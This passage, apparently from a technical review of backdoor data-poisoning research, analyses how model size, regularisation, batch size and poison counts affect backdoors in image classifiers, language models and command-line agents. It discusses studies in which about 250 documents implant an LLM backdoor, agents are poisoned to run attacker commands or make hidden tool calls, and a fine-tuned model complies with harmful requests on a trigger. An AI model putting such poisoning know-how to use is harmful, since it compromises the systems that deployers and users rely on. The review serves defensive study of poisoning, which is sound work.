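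To test whether the poisoned and clean models were exactly equivalent, one experiment added a coordinate that was zero in all clean data. The two models' predictions matched to two decimal places on 100 test inputs.

The extended version covers linear models and ReLU networks, uses seven datasets of images, text and tables, and again reports attack success rates of 100%. No existing network is wide enough to meet the theorem's conditions, so the network results support the one-poison hypothesis but don't test the proof. The poisons in those networks could also be much longer than clean inputs, whereas Hayase and Oh's single poisoned photograph had to look ordinary and had only a small effect on a real network.

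## Model size, number of classes and regularisation in experiments

In most experiments, larger networks learn backdoors more easily than smaller ones. The comparisons are hard to interpret because the larger network often also differs in design, has higher accuracy or is trained for a different length of time. Extra width adds capacity but, depending on how the network is set up, can also keep the hidden features fixed or speed up training. The number of classes seems to matter less than the number of poisoned examples per trigger. Strong regularisation can block a weak trigger with little loss of clean accuracy.

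### Very wide networks and lost accuracy

*Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can withstand some poisoning if it is wide enough but not too wide. The attacker uses no trigger and either shifts the training inputs or flips some of the labels, but not both. The theorems bound the error on clean inputs.

The network computes

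f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ max(0, wₛ·x)

where m is the width. The output weights aₛ are fixed at +1 or −1, so training changes only the hidden weights wₛ. All inputs have length 1, and the theory assumes that an infinitely wide lazy network could separate the classes with a margin γ. If n is the number of examples and S is the combined length of all the shifts, one of the guarantees holds for

1/γ⁸ ≤ m ≤ n/(γ⁴S²),

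apart from constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.5, the lower limit is 256 units. The upper limit is 1,600 units when S is 10, and the two limits meet when S is 25.

Each shift must also be shorter than about γ/√d, which is 0.018 for images of 784 pixels. A white square of strength 3 shifts a digit image of length 9 by about a third of the image's length, so this guarantee does not cover the digit example.

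The upper limit on width may be a product of the proof rather than a property of the network. The proof allows a shift of length δ to change the output by as much as √(md) × δ, which grows with the width m. By a new calculation, the typical sensitivity of a random network of this kind is about √(d/2), regardless of width. With 10,000 units (m) and 784 pixels (d), the factor is 2,800 in the proof but typically about 20. Wang, Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that their theory does not show that excess width does harm.

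Their experiments do show that extra width can do harm when the training data is poisoned. They trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose steadily with width without poison, but with poison, accuracy on clean test images rose, levelled off and then fell. This happened on both datasets, for shifted inputs and for flipped labels.

The authors' conference slides conclude that extremely overparameterised networks are more susceptible to attacks. That holds for attacks meant to lower accuracy. A backdoor attack is meant to leave accuracy on clean data unchanged, so the falling accuracy curve doesn't show whether these networks are more or less susceptible to backdoors.

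### Experiments that compare model sizes

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports the clearest effect of model size. A contrastive model has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for captions. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. The attacker adds images that carry a patch, with captions about the target class.

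To save computing time, Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the model's vectors for different images became once the images carried the patch. Their score is the rise in average similarity, in standard deviations of the similarity between ordinary images. They trained eight models at each size:

- With 1 million parameters, the backdoor never worked.
- With 5 million, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3.
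- With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

In the paper's main test, 300 poisoned images among 3 million gave a score of about 5 and an attack success rate of about 50%, so a score of 5 does not mean that the trigger works on every image. The larger models were also more accurate, so size may have helped the attack by giving the models better image features in general.

The same study varied the dataset size. With 300 poisoned images, the score barely changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 images to 3 million, although the poison fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the score held steady up to a million images and then declined. The poison count therefore mattered much more than the fraction, except when the count was low and the dataset very large.

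Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, came closer to isolating the effect of width. They studied federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Their attack uses rare natural inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", instead of an added trigger. They changed the width of the convolutional layers in a nine-layer network and kept its depth fixed. The backdoor was easier to insert in the wide version than in the thin one.

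The same pattern appeared in a language network that classified tweets by sentiment. The experiments set its two main dimensions, which determine most of its parameters, to 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easy to implant at 100 and above, and harder below that. The smaller networks were also worse at their ordinary task, so a defender who chose one for protection would lose accuracy.

*SoK* compared different designs by training 11,120 poisoned models from four pretrained networks. VGG-19 was usually the most vulnerable and AlexNet the least, and the researchers attribute this to VGG's larger number of units. But ResNet-152, which has eight times as many layers as VGG-19, was less vulnerable than VGG at low poison fractions, so depth alone cannot explain the ranking.

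The training set-up may partly explain why the attack success rate differed between AlexNet and the other three networks. At first, the researchers trained only the last layer and any batch-normalisation layers. AlexNet has no batch-normalisation layers, so only its last layer was trained, and its attack success rate was close to zero. The rate rose sharply once the researchers trained all of AlexNet's fully connected layers. Those layers are almost the same size in AlexNet and VGG, but the two networks apply dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, at different points. The researchers say they are not sure which difference matters.

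Trigger size could matter more than the choice of network. With 1% of images poisoned, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the attack's success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested NasNet and a much smaller network from the same family, NasNet-Mobile. The attacker replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images. The table gives attack success rates on photographs of five kinds of flowers and on CIFAR-10.

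| Trigger | Flowers, NasNet | Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10, NasNet | CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, fixed position | 65% | 33% | 74% | 67% |
| Square, random position | 58% | 15% | 53% | 43% |
| Faint stripes | 18% | 14% | 63% | 79% |
| Low-variance pattern | 6% | 12% | 6% | 16% |

The larger network learned the squares better on both datasets. The smaller one learned the low-variance pattern better, and also learned the stripes better on CIFAR-10. It trained for longer too, stopping after about 27 passes through the data on average, compared with 17 for the larger network.

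The experiment by Truong and colleagues does not test the theory that low-variance directions favour the attacker, so the weak results for their low-variance pattern do not contradict it. The theory compares triggers of equal length, but they blended that pattern at half strength and applied the squares at full strength.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

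| Poison fraction | Passes | Attack success, ResNet-18 | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 72% | 96% | 98% |
| 5% | 50 | 53% | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every row, and the difference shrank as the poison fraction rose. ResNet-50 is both deeper and wider than ResNet-18, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and width. The more accurate network also had an advantage, because the attacker's label was always the class after the true one, and a network had to recognise the image as well as the trigger.

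Few recent tests appear to vary width and depth separately. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) compared a VGG network with 20 million parameters, a MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million and an even smaller ResNet-20. At one learning rate for the honest participants, the backdoor became stronger and lasted longer in the VGG network. The researchers suggest that its greater capacity slows the forgetting of the backdoor, but the three networks differ in design as well as size.

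*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, but it varied only the size of the side branch meant to absorb the backdoor. Size hardly mattered when the trigger was a patch or a blended pattern. When the trigger warped the image or differed from image to image, only the large branch absorbed the backdoor. This fits the earlier argument that a fixed patch needs only one spare unit per layer, while a more complicated trigger needs more.

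### Why width has no single effect

Widening a network always adds capacity. In very small networks, the extra capacity can determine whether a backdoor is possible at all, which may be why the contrastive models with 1 million parameters failed to learn one. It matters less once a network has spare units.

Width can also keep the hidden units from changing much. The following calculation is new and concerns one training step on one input of length 1. About half of the m hidden units are active, and the step changes the output by 0.1. In the network of Wang, Mianjy and Arora, which divides the sum over units by √m, each active unit's response changes by 0.2/√m. If the network divides the sum by m instead, and the learning rate grows with m to compensate, each active unit's response changes by 0.2 at any width.

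| Width | Change per unit, sum divided by √m | Change per unit, sum divided by m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.2 |

Before training, a unit's weighted sum w·x is typically about 1 in size. With the first kind of scaling, a very wide network therefore fits the example while barely changing each unit's weights, which is called lazy training. With the second kind, the units can turn towards a trigger however wide the network is. So the scaling can determine whether a network of a given width learns features, which affects how strong a trigger has to be.

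The third effect of width is on training speed. Most networks also train their output weights. With ordinary starting weights and the same learning rate, each step then changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to the width, because every active unit contributes. A network 100 times as wide moves its predictions about 100 times as far in the first step, so experiments that compare widths at one learning rate also compare different amounts of training.

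These effects reconcile the experiments. The small contrastive models probably lacked capacity, so adding parameters helped the attacker. The extremely wide networks of Wang, Mianjy and Arora had ample capacity, and their accuracy may have fallen because they fitted the corrupted examples too closely. Neither experiment measured backdoor success in a very wide network as its hidden units became harder to move. Testing this would require holding the scaling fixed, tuning the learning rate at each width and recording how far the hidden units turn towards the trigger.

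### The number of classes

Schneider and colleagues also tested their many-trigger attack on the standard version of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each trigger was a grid of 30 black or white cells. The grids were again either random or related, meaning that similar classes had similar grids.

| Poisoned images in total | Average per class | Success, related grids | Success, random grids |
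|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |

With random grids, the attack went from failure to complete success as the number of images per class rose from five to eight. With related grids, two images per class produced most of the effect. The number of outputs was the same in every row, so the difference came from the poison count and how the triggers were related.

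Poisoning more images in some classes can make the attack more successful in others. Schneider and colleagues poisoned exactly one image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount grew, the success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%, but it did not rise with random grids.

The likely reason is that the network learned to respond to individual cells of the grid. For instance, a cell that is white for many animal classes can shift the prediction towards animals. Once the network has learned this from other classes, a single poisoned image may be enough to connect a new combination of cells to its class. With random grids, a cell's colour is unrelated to the kind of class, so learning one trigger does little to help the network learn the next.

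The experiment shows that many outputs can share hidden features for recognising triggers, so an attacker who targets more classes does not always need proportionally more poison. It does not show whether having more outputs makes a network easier or harder to backdoor with a single trigger, because the number of outputs never changed. A direct test would keep the images, network and poisoned examples the same and change only how finely the labels divide the images. CIFAR-100 would allow this, since its 100 classes are also sorted into 20 broader groups.

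Truong and colleagues varied the number of classes that the poisoned images came from while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. They drew the images either from one class or from all classes except the target. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 58% with one source class and 97% with all of them. They suggest that a trigger spread across many classes is easier to learn. If all the poisoned images show birds, the network can learn the rule "bird with stripes", and the stripes may then fail as a trigger on images of other classes, such as trucks.

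### Regularisation

Cinà and colleagues studied regularisation by giving the poisoned examples a gradually increasing weight. Training minimises

clean loss + β × poison loss + λ × penalty.

A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on fresh triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, changes with β, the weight given to poisoned examples in training. At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no effect, and at β = 1 each counts as much as a clean one. The faster the curve falls, the more readily the model learns the backdoor. For simple models, the slope at β = 0 can be computed from the model trained on clean data, so a defender can compare many settings without retraining on the poison.

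They applied this to linear classifiers and kernel models on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images and 10% poison. Some settings were safe, meaning they gave high accuracy on clean images and a low attack success rate. For the kernel models, the safe settings combined strong regularisation with a wide kernel, which treats inputs far apart as similar. The paper is inconsistent about linear classifiers. According to one passage, the safe settings have weak regularisation, but according to the learning curves and the conclusion, strong regularisation is safer. Fewer settings were safe when the triggers were larger or more visible.

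A small example, calculated for this report, shows why safe settings can exist. The training set has 10,000 inputs, each with two coordinates. The first coordinate is the true class, +1 or −1, with 5,000 inputs in each class, and the second is zero on clean inputs. The attacker takes 50 negative inputs, sets their second coordinate to 3 and relabels them +1. A linear model then minimises the total squared error plus λ times the squared length of its weights.

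| Total penalty λ | Score of a clean positive input | Score of a triggered negative input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 475 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 4,500 | 0.68 | −0.53 |

All 10,000 examples support the weight on the first coordinate, but only 50 support the weight on the second, so the same penalty shrinks the second weight much more. The attack fails above λ = 475, and every clean input keeps its correct label. If the trigger's strength is 6 instead of 3, λ has to reach about 2,200 to stop the attack. On real data, useful features also vary in how many examples support them, and a penalty that large would probably remove some of them.

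Granziol and Flynn found the opposite tendency in their linear model, where a larger penalty often made the attack more successful. The class means in their model are equal, so the trigger competes only with random noise. In the example here, it competes with a strong class feature, and the penalty weakens the trigger more than that feature.

The slope was much less informative for neural networks. For the ResNets in the earlier table, the version of the slope closest to β = 0 was always between 0.995 and the maximum of 1, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

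Other kinds of regularisation act on the hidden layers or the outputs. Truong and colleagues tried four of them on ResNet-50 with a black square as the trigger, training 50 networks for each. Without regularisation, the average attack success rate was 82%. The best method, which controls how close images of different classes lie to one another in the last hidden layer, reduced it to 51%, but the results varied widely between runs. Two others, a different penalty on distances in that layer and a penalty on large outputs, reduced it by less. All three slightly lowered clean accuracy. The fourth method, which trains the network on mixtures of two images' hidden representations and labels, gave no protection. The effect of regularisation on backdoors therefore depends on whether the particular method penalises learning the trigger more than learning the ordinary features.

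### How early networks learn the poison

Networks usually learn the poison early in training, so shorter training is unlikely to work as regularisation against it. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger on 10% of the images. Most of the poisoned images ended up with a low loss, but some clean images had an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold could separate the two groups.

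Their defence therefore works in rounds. It keeps the half of the training set with the lowest loss, which has a higher poison fraction than the full set, and trains a new model on it. Repeating this and making the model unlearn the rejected images produces a model that mainly recognises the backdoor. The separation improves with each round at first, which is good evidence that the poison was easier for this network to learn than most clean images. But 10% is a high poisoning rate, equal to 5,000 images with the same trigger.

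Schneider and colleagues' random grids are a counterexample. The network learned them only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit, and stopping earlier prevented the backdoor. Each grid appeared on only a few images, so its gradients had little chance to add up. The related grids took effect gradually throughout training, and stopping early enough to block them would also have greatly reduced accuracy on clean data.

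Batch size can affect the attack's success as much as the number of passes over the training data. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested language models that describe computer code. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at batch size 1 to under 5% at batch size 32. The researchers explain that clean examples in the same batch dilute the poison.

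Too little training may be part of the reason. If the learning rate stays the same and each update averages over its batch, every example, clean or poisoned, has 1/32 of the influence per pass at a batch size of 32 that it would have at a batch size of 1. One of the three models also did badly at its ordinary task at batch size 32. It scored 2.7 on a standard measure of text quality, while the other two scored above 17.

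## Number or share of poisoned documents in language models

For simple backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents predicts an attack's success much better than their share of the training data. In one large study, 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The law for learned features does not explain this, because it predicts that more poison is needed as the clean data grow. However, a more complicated backdoor failed with 250 documents at every model size, and some poisoned examples had almost no effect until researchers added clean data.

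### 250 documents at four model sizes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers usually give larger models more text, so if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, larger models would be harder to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text, to separate the effect of data from that of model size.

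That makes eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every version with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers detected the gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, given a model's predictions. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. They generated text from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably worse.

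With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Testing only three poison counts gives a rough estimate of how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The successes and failures would have been the same if the requirement had risen from 110 documents for the smallest dataset to 240 for the largest. The training curves give more precise evidence. With 500 poisoned documents in the data, the backdoor appeared after the models had seen about the same number of them, regardless of model or dataset size. Any growth in the requirement must therefore be small compared with the 43-fold growth in the data between the smallest and largest datasets.

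### What matters during training

A second set of experiments used Pythia, an openly available family of language models. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

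The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made little difference. The researchers took versions of the model that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of text, and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Ten poisoned examples produce ten updates if they are spread across ten batches, but only one if they are all in the same batch.

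### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, often to make a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the researchers ran each setting five times. Dataset size had little effect on the attack's success rate.

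They also fitted a formula to these results. It gives the attack success rate as

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. The requirement grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. As the researchers acknowledge, many other formulas would fit about as well over this range, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far larger than those tested.

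OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results with the language-switching backdoor. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples needed differs greatly between behaviours, even where it hardly depends on the amount of clean data. In *SilentCall*, which fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. Runs with 750 could fail even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the training set, so a large share did not make up for a low number. However, the amount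 of clean data in those runs varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold for Llama, so they are a weaker test of whether the number needed stays nearly constant.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean data can weaken or nearly remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate close to zero. The finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents therefore applies when the poison is spread throughout training.

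Training that directly opposes the backdoor works faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same kind of training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The researchers did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the full process that turns a model into a commercial assistant.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the conclusion to this experimental setup and to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in much larger models.

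### Testing the quartic law

Seddik and Seddik describe their law for learned features as the theoretical counterpart of these results. Under that law, the trigger strength α that an attacker needs is proportional to π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoned fraction of one class. If the poison count stays fixed and the clean data grow 20-fold, π falls 20-fold. The required strength still rises, but by a factor of 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, compared with 20^(1/2), or about 4.5, for fixed features.

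The law matches the experiments less well when the trigger cannot get stronger. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in all their pretraining runs. Under the law, πα⁴ is constant for a given success rate, so if α is fixed, π must be fixed too. The attacker then needs 20 times as many poisoned documents for 20 times as much data, as with fixed features. Since 100 documents were too few for the smallest model, the law predicts that the largest would need more than 2,000, but 250 were enough.

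A defender of the law could reply that the strength of a text trigger depends on the model, because each model converts text into vectors in its own way. A larger model might respond more strongly to the same trigger. A response about 1.7 times as strong would be enough to reduce the number of poisoned documents required from 2,000 to 250, because 8^(1/4) is about 1.7.

That reply does not work for the runs where model size was unchanged. With half the standard amount of text, 100 poisoned documents failed. Twice the standard amount is four times as much text as in those runs, so the law would require more than 400 documents, but 250 succeeded. The law may still be right about the direction of the effect, since feature learning does reduce the strength an attacker needs, but it does not explain why the number of documents needed stays nearly constant.

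The most likely reason is that the law leaves out training time. It describes the weights that minimise the average loss over unlimited data, but a language model typically sees each pretraining document only once or a few times. The earlier estimate of how fast a network learns a trigger fits better because dataset size cancels out when the number of passes through the data is fixed.

The kernel formulas also depend only on the number of poisoned examples if the total penalty is fixed and clean inputs do not vary in the trigger's direction. A trigger string that never occurs in ordinary text roughly meets the second condition.

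The effect of the learning rate only partly supports the explanation based on training time. If each poisoned example changed the model by an amount proportional to the learning rate, cutting the rate to a sixteenth would require 16 times as many poisoned examples, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed only 4.5 times as many.

### A solvable model of the damage to clean performance

Poison can also make a model worse at its ordinary task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this damage rather than backdoor success. In their pretraining runs, perplexity on clean text rose roughly in proportion to εᵃ, where ε is the poison fraction and a is a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time.

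A fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models give an exponent of 2. The clean loss is at its minimum at the best weights for clean data, so a small shift in the weights raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift. A small poison fraction ε shifts the weights in proportion to ε, so the clean loss rises in proportion to ε².

Halder and colleagues obtained other exponents from a linear regression with P coordinates and D training examples. Each example affects one coordinate, chosen at random. The chance that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The learner caps the influence of each example at a level τ. Raising τ preserves more information from large clean examples but gives poisoned examples more influence, so the best cap balances the errors from these two effects.

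The result depends on how many examples each coordinate receives:

- With few examples per coordinate, the added error is roughly τ^(−q) + ετ². A poisoned coordinate has too little clean data to correct it, so its squared error is about τ², and ε determines how many coordinates suffer this. The best cap gives an error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- With many examples per coordinate, every coordinate receives both clean and poisoned data. The poison shifts each one by about ετ, and the added error is roughly (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)². The best cap gives an error proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

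The next table shows how much the damage would fall under each exponent if an attacker cut the poison fraction to a hundredth of its original value. In a smooth model, the damage would fall 10,000-fold.

| Tail exponent q | Exponent, few examples per coordinate | Damage falls by a factor of | Exponent, many examples per coordinate | Damage falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.00 | 100 |
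| 3 | 0.60 | 16 | 1.33 | 460 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 22 | 1.50 | 1,000 |

With few examples per coordinate, a little poison therefore does more damage than a smooth model would predict. Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched both sets of exponents. At q = 2, the exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of examples per coordinate decreased.

In this model, the meaning of a poison fraction depends on the number of coordinates. On average, each coordinate receives εD/P poisoned examples, which is the total number of poisoned examples divided by the number of coordinates. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and there are 10 coordinates, each coordinate receives about five poisoned examples among 1,000, so its poison fraction is close to the overall 0.5%. With 10,000 coordinates, about 50 receive a poisoned example and the rest receive none. The overall fraction then indicates how rare the damage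 is, but not how severe it is at the affected coordinates.

A backdoor attacker wants a large effect in one place, which an average over all clean inputs can miss. The following extension to backdoors is new and unpublished. If the attacker puts all m poisoned examples on one coordinate, only about D/P clean examples there counteract them. When developers increase model size P and dataset size D in proportion, D/P stays constant, and so does the number of poisoned examples needed to outweigh the clean ones.

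This would explain a constant count across model sizes, but it also predicts that, for a model of fixed size, four times as much data needs four times as much poison. The runs of Souly and colleagues contradict this, unless clean text hardly uses the coordinate. A rare trigger could meet that condition, but then the constant count would no longer depend on the ratio of data to parameters.

Halder and colleagues link their results to real language models only tentatively, using several assumptions about the last part of training. They expect the exponent for ample data to hold only when the poison fraction is not much smaller than the ratio of effective parameters to effective data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the raw ratio of parameters to tokens is 0.05, tens of thousands of times the poison fraction in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their runs also used larger poison fractions than most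 backdoor studies, so the fitted curve may not apply to a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Larger models and more complicated backdoors

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harder task for the attacker. They tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the pretraining data, so the backdoor had to survive later training on clean data that taught the model to follow instructions and use a command line.

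The models used the Qwen3 design, had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The following results were measured after all the clean training, and are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 samples | Success per single sample | Range per single sample, three runs |
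|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 1.5% to 25.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2% to 61.8% |

For the first column of results, Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But the measure makes rare behaviour look common. If every response had an independent 1% chance of containing the command, about 28% of prompts would count as successes.

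If every response from the 1.7-billion-parameter models had the same 10.9% chance of success, about 98% of prompts would have succeeded at least once. Only 52% did, so successes must have clustered in certain prompts and training runs.

The later training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. These results are compatible with those for Pythia and GPT-3.5-turbo, where a little further training nearly removed a backdoor, because that training directly taught the opposite of the attacker's behaviour. The clean data here contained neither the trigger nor corrected responses to it.

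Larger models were also more vulnerable to the other trigger, but its any-of-32 rate was only 10.5% in the largest model. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models almost never produced it without a trigger.

### Does the size trend conflict with a near-constant count?

Hu and colleagues varied only the model's size, giving every model the same amount of text and the same roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, while Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document and extra clean text weakens the attack slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel, leaving the number of poisoned documents needed almost constant. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples.

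The studies also tested different behaviours and measured them differently. Producing gibberish requires no skill, and Souly and colleagues measured it directly after pretraining. The backdoor in the agent study worked only if the model memorised a specific command, linked it to requests in a format it had never seen during pretraining, and retained that link through further training. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations. If so, their trend reflects how well a backdoor survives further training more than how many documents are needed to create one.

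A few smaller runs are a closer comparison because their training data grew with the model. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after all training was zero for every model size and trigger tested. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the any-of-32 rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

These figures show neither a constant effect nor a steady trend. Each comes from a single training run, and the rates at 0.1% poison varied widely between runs. The failures at 250 documents are more informative because they occurred in all five runs at that count. They show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor, though they do not refute the result for gibberish.

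### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data makes a poisoning attack work. Most accounts of poisoning say that clean data either weakens an attack or has no effect on it.

Their simplest experiment resembles the digit example. They took a small network that already recognised handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7". The training set also included ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels. The trained network labelled almost all patched images of 0 to 4 as "7", but only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

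The researchers then added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, and the second rate rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 clean images of the other digits, it fell to 6.2%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training cannot explain the difference.

In the original training set, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to label these digits "7" without using the patch. Clean images of the same digits contradict that rule, leaving the patch as the only feature that predicts the false label.

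The effect was larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for requests that contained a particular user name, the trigger. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72% of questions containing the trigger and to none of the others.

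Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also brought the rate to zero, so the clean data had to resemble the poison in everything except the trigger and the trait. In a training set of fixed size, the poison worked best at an intermediate share. With 30,000 examples, the rate was 59% when 30% were poisoned and zero when all were.

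### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression that has two weights, one for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both features, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights, and the ridge penalty determines how that sum is divided. The task affects the whole prompt and response, while the trigger is only a name, so the task needs a much smaller weight than the trigger to produce the trait. Training therefore assigns nearly all of the trait to the task. An ordinary question that contains the name does not involve the task, so the trait does not appear.

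In the rescaled form of the model, let s be the share of the trait assigned to the task and g the share assigned to the trigger. Training minimises

p(1 − s − g)² + (a + k)s² + cg²

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of closely matching clean examples, and a and c are the penalties on the two shares. Clean examples penalise s because they show the task without the trait. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

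g = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + k)).

The next table uses the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Poisoned examples p | Clean examples k | Share assigned to the trigger g |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

The first few thousand clean examples make a large difference, and the next 95,000 add little. With unlimited clean data, g approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the poison count. This partly matches the experiments, where a model trained with 100,000 clean lists needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned the backdoor at all.

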